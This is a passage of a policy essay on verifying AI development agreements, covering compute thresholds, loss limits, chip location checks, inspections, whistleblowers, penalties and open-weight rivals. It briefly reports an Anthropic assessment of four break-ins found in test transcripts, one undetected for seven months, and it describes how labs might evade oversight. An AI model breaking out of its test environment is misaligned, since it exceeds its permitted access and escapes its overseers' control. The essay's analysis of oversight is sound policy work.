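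Distillation weakens a compute threshold more directly. A lab could train one very large model, legally or otherwise, and then use its answers to train many small ones. If the 8-billion-parameter chatbot learned from such answers, its own training would still come to 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, and an inspector who counted only that would miss most of the computation behind it. Regulators can add the large model's computation to the small one's total, but they would have to know where the training text came from.

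A model can also do better by using more computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, brought a one-off jump in performance and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning from Llama 3.1 405B would take about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Training Llama took as much computation as almost five billion such answers would. A training threshold doesn't count the computation used to answer. Aguirre's cap on running models does, but at full efficiency it would still let Llama produce about 120 million tokens a second, enough to run more than a million copies at 100 tokens a second each.

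### Limiting loss instead of computation

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards, and published the company's figures partly to start discussion of such standards. Each lab would promise not to push its loss below a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a limit on FLOP, a limit on loss would not weaken as methods improved, because a better method would lower the loss and bring the lab closer to the limit.

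A limit on loss would miss whatever happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, despite almost three years of progress. A limit on loss would have detected almost none of that progress, and it would give labs a reason to rely even more on reinforcement learning.

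Labs split text into tokens differently and test on different data, so one lab's loss is hard to compare with another's. An inspector could make the losses comparable by running the same text through every model and measuring the loss per character.

Loss might be more useful for policing breadth. An inspector could compare how well a model predicts text from a hundred fields, much as Rathi and Radford did to check whether filtering had removed medical knowledge. If a lab says its model specializes in chemistry, the model should predict contracts and court judgments badly. This test would be harder to cheat on than an exam, but only if the lab handed over the model it really used.

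### Inspecting chips, data centres and staff

Carlsmith sees significant leverage in the supply of computing power, because frontier AI needs so much of it and the chips come from a specific supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. A government could require every chip sale to be registered and later check that the chips were where their owners said.

Inspectors could check roughly where a chip is by having it use a secret key to answer a signal from a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the server receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. That is enough to show that a chip registered in Texas has not moved to Asia. The check would not reveal what the chip was doing, and chips that companies had already bought might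 lack the feature.

A frontier training run is hard to hide because satellites and electricity records could reveal it. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, and that many chips draw about 11 megawatts, not counting cooling. But the treaty would require registration starting at 16 chips. A cluster that size draws about 11 kilowatts, as much as four or five kitchen ovens, which is too little for those methods to detect.

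In a registered data centre, inspectors could also check the computation a lab reports against the number of chips it used and how long they ran. If 16,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they take about 69 days to reach 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A lab that ran them for that long but reported half that amount would have to explain what they did for the other five weeks. Yonadav Shavit suggested a stricter check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The lab would save copies of the model at intervals during training, and inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether the declared data and method produced the next copy.

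Shavit's method was meant to verify rules about large training runs, but it would also work quite well for checking a promise to stay narrow. Inspectors who can see the training data can judge from it what a model might have learned. If a lab said it was building a protein model and the data included a million court judgments, inspectors would have good reason to ask why. However, labs guard their training data closely, and a lab that had only made a voluntary promise could refuse to share it.

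Embedded evaluators could see the data and much else that chip records leave out. Amodei wants them to examine a lab's training process as well as its finished models, and to report incidents. That would let them notice a plan to broaden a model before training began. Early notice matters because risks now emerge earlier, during development, according to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The paper also says that AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers, so its inspectors depend on the labs' cooperation.

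Outside review can help uncover breaches, but sometimes only months later, as Anthropic's experience shows. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of the four break-ins mentioned earlier by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, which the company came across in August while collecting material to share with METR. They contained the fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The fourth break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, even though it was recorded on the company's own computers and nobody had been trying to hide it.

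Evaluators may also be unable to tell the public what they find. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user complains that METR was allowed to share almost none of the data behind a graph of Anthropic's progress. Labs have good reasons to protect trade secrets, but a promise that only evaluators can check puts pressure on a lab only if they are allowed to announce a breach.

Whistleblowers are the best source on secret projects, because they know what the work is for. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows of a forbidden project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 200 people know, there is an 87% chance that at least one reports it that year. If only 20 know, the chance is 18%. AI that automates research therefore makes projects easier to hide, because a lab needs fewer people.

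Staff also need to be able to speak out without ruining themselves. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing employees' vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms only after reporters exposed them. SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. It would give less help to an engineer who thought a model had become too general, because generality is neither illegal nor catastrophic in itself.

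### What would follow a breach

Bad publicity is the only penalty that every voluntary promise carries. It works best when the promise is clear and the public cares about it. A promise to limit generality may be unclear, and the public may not care if it is broken, because customers generally like models that can do more. Basu sums up the terms of September's White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

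A public promise can have legal consequences even without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a false statement to consumers as a deceptive practice. Facebook settled such a case over privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement. A lab that advertised its models as narrow and secretly broadened them might face a similar case. It could avoid one by announcing that it had dropped the promise, as labs have done with other safety promises.

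A contract would be harder to escape. A lab could deposit a large sum with a third party and agree to forfeit it if an independent panel found that its models had gone beyond their field. The lab could do this alone, which would avoid the antitrust problem raised by a contract between rival labs. The panel would still need a definition of "field" that could hold up in court.

Fines have to be large enough to make up for the breaches that nobody catches. If a lab gains $10 billion by breaking a rule and regulators catch half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed $20 billion to make the breach unprofitable. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. At the same detection rate, that would deter only breaches worth less than $750 million.

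Losing the right to sell a model is a much stronger penalty than a fine. If the same company earned a fifth of its turnover in Europe, an order to withdraw its models could cost it up to $10 billion a year, more than six times the maximum fine. But an order to stop selling has little effect on a model the lab uses only for its own research. A court would have to order the lab to stop training or using it, and would have to act quickly because a training run like Llama's takes about ten weeks. A judge who took three months to decide would rule after the run had finished.

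Between countries, the usual penalties are trade measures, such as refusing to sell a violator advanced chips. These take time to work, because the violator can keep using the chips it already has. Carlsmith mentions a more drastic arrangement, in which countries would build their data centres so that others could easily attack them if cooperation broke down. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. A credible threat of attack might deter cheating, but it could also start a war over a mistaken accusation. It would therefore require much better evidence than anyone could gather about a model's breadth.

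No world government exists to impose these penalties, and Carlsmith isn't convinced that one would be desirable. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes an expert who thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Under those treaties, inspectors could at least count missiles.

### Labs outside any agreement

Some developers will not join, and they are not far behind the leading closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each leading open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

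How far open-weight models lag depends on the date and the measure. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, but the gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated a gap of about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Both figures leave out unreleased models, so the most advanced labs may be further ahead than they appear.

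The longest wait that Amodei would impose between generations of models is about three months. If the leading labs stopped and Moonshot kept up its recent pace, it could match their public models by the spring. It might take longer, because developers that follow the leaders can copy their methods and train on their models' answers, and both would become scarcer if the leaders stopped.

Labs that agreed to stay narrow could immediately lose customers to a free general model nearly as good as the one they had withdrawn.

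Governments have some power over foreign AI companies. They can keep a company from selling its services, forbid domestic cloud companies to host its models, and restrict the chips it needs for its next model. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have come too late for models already released, because anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep running it, or train it on the hacking material that Moonshot left out, whatever happens to Moonshot.
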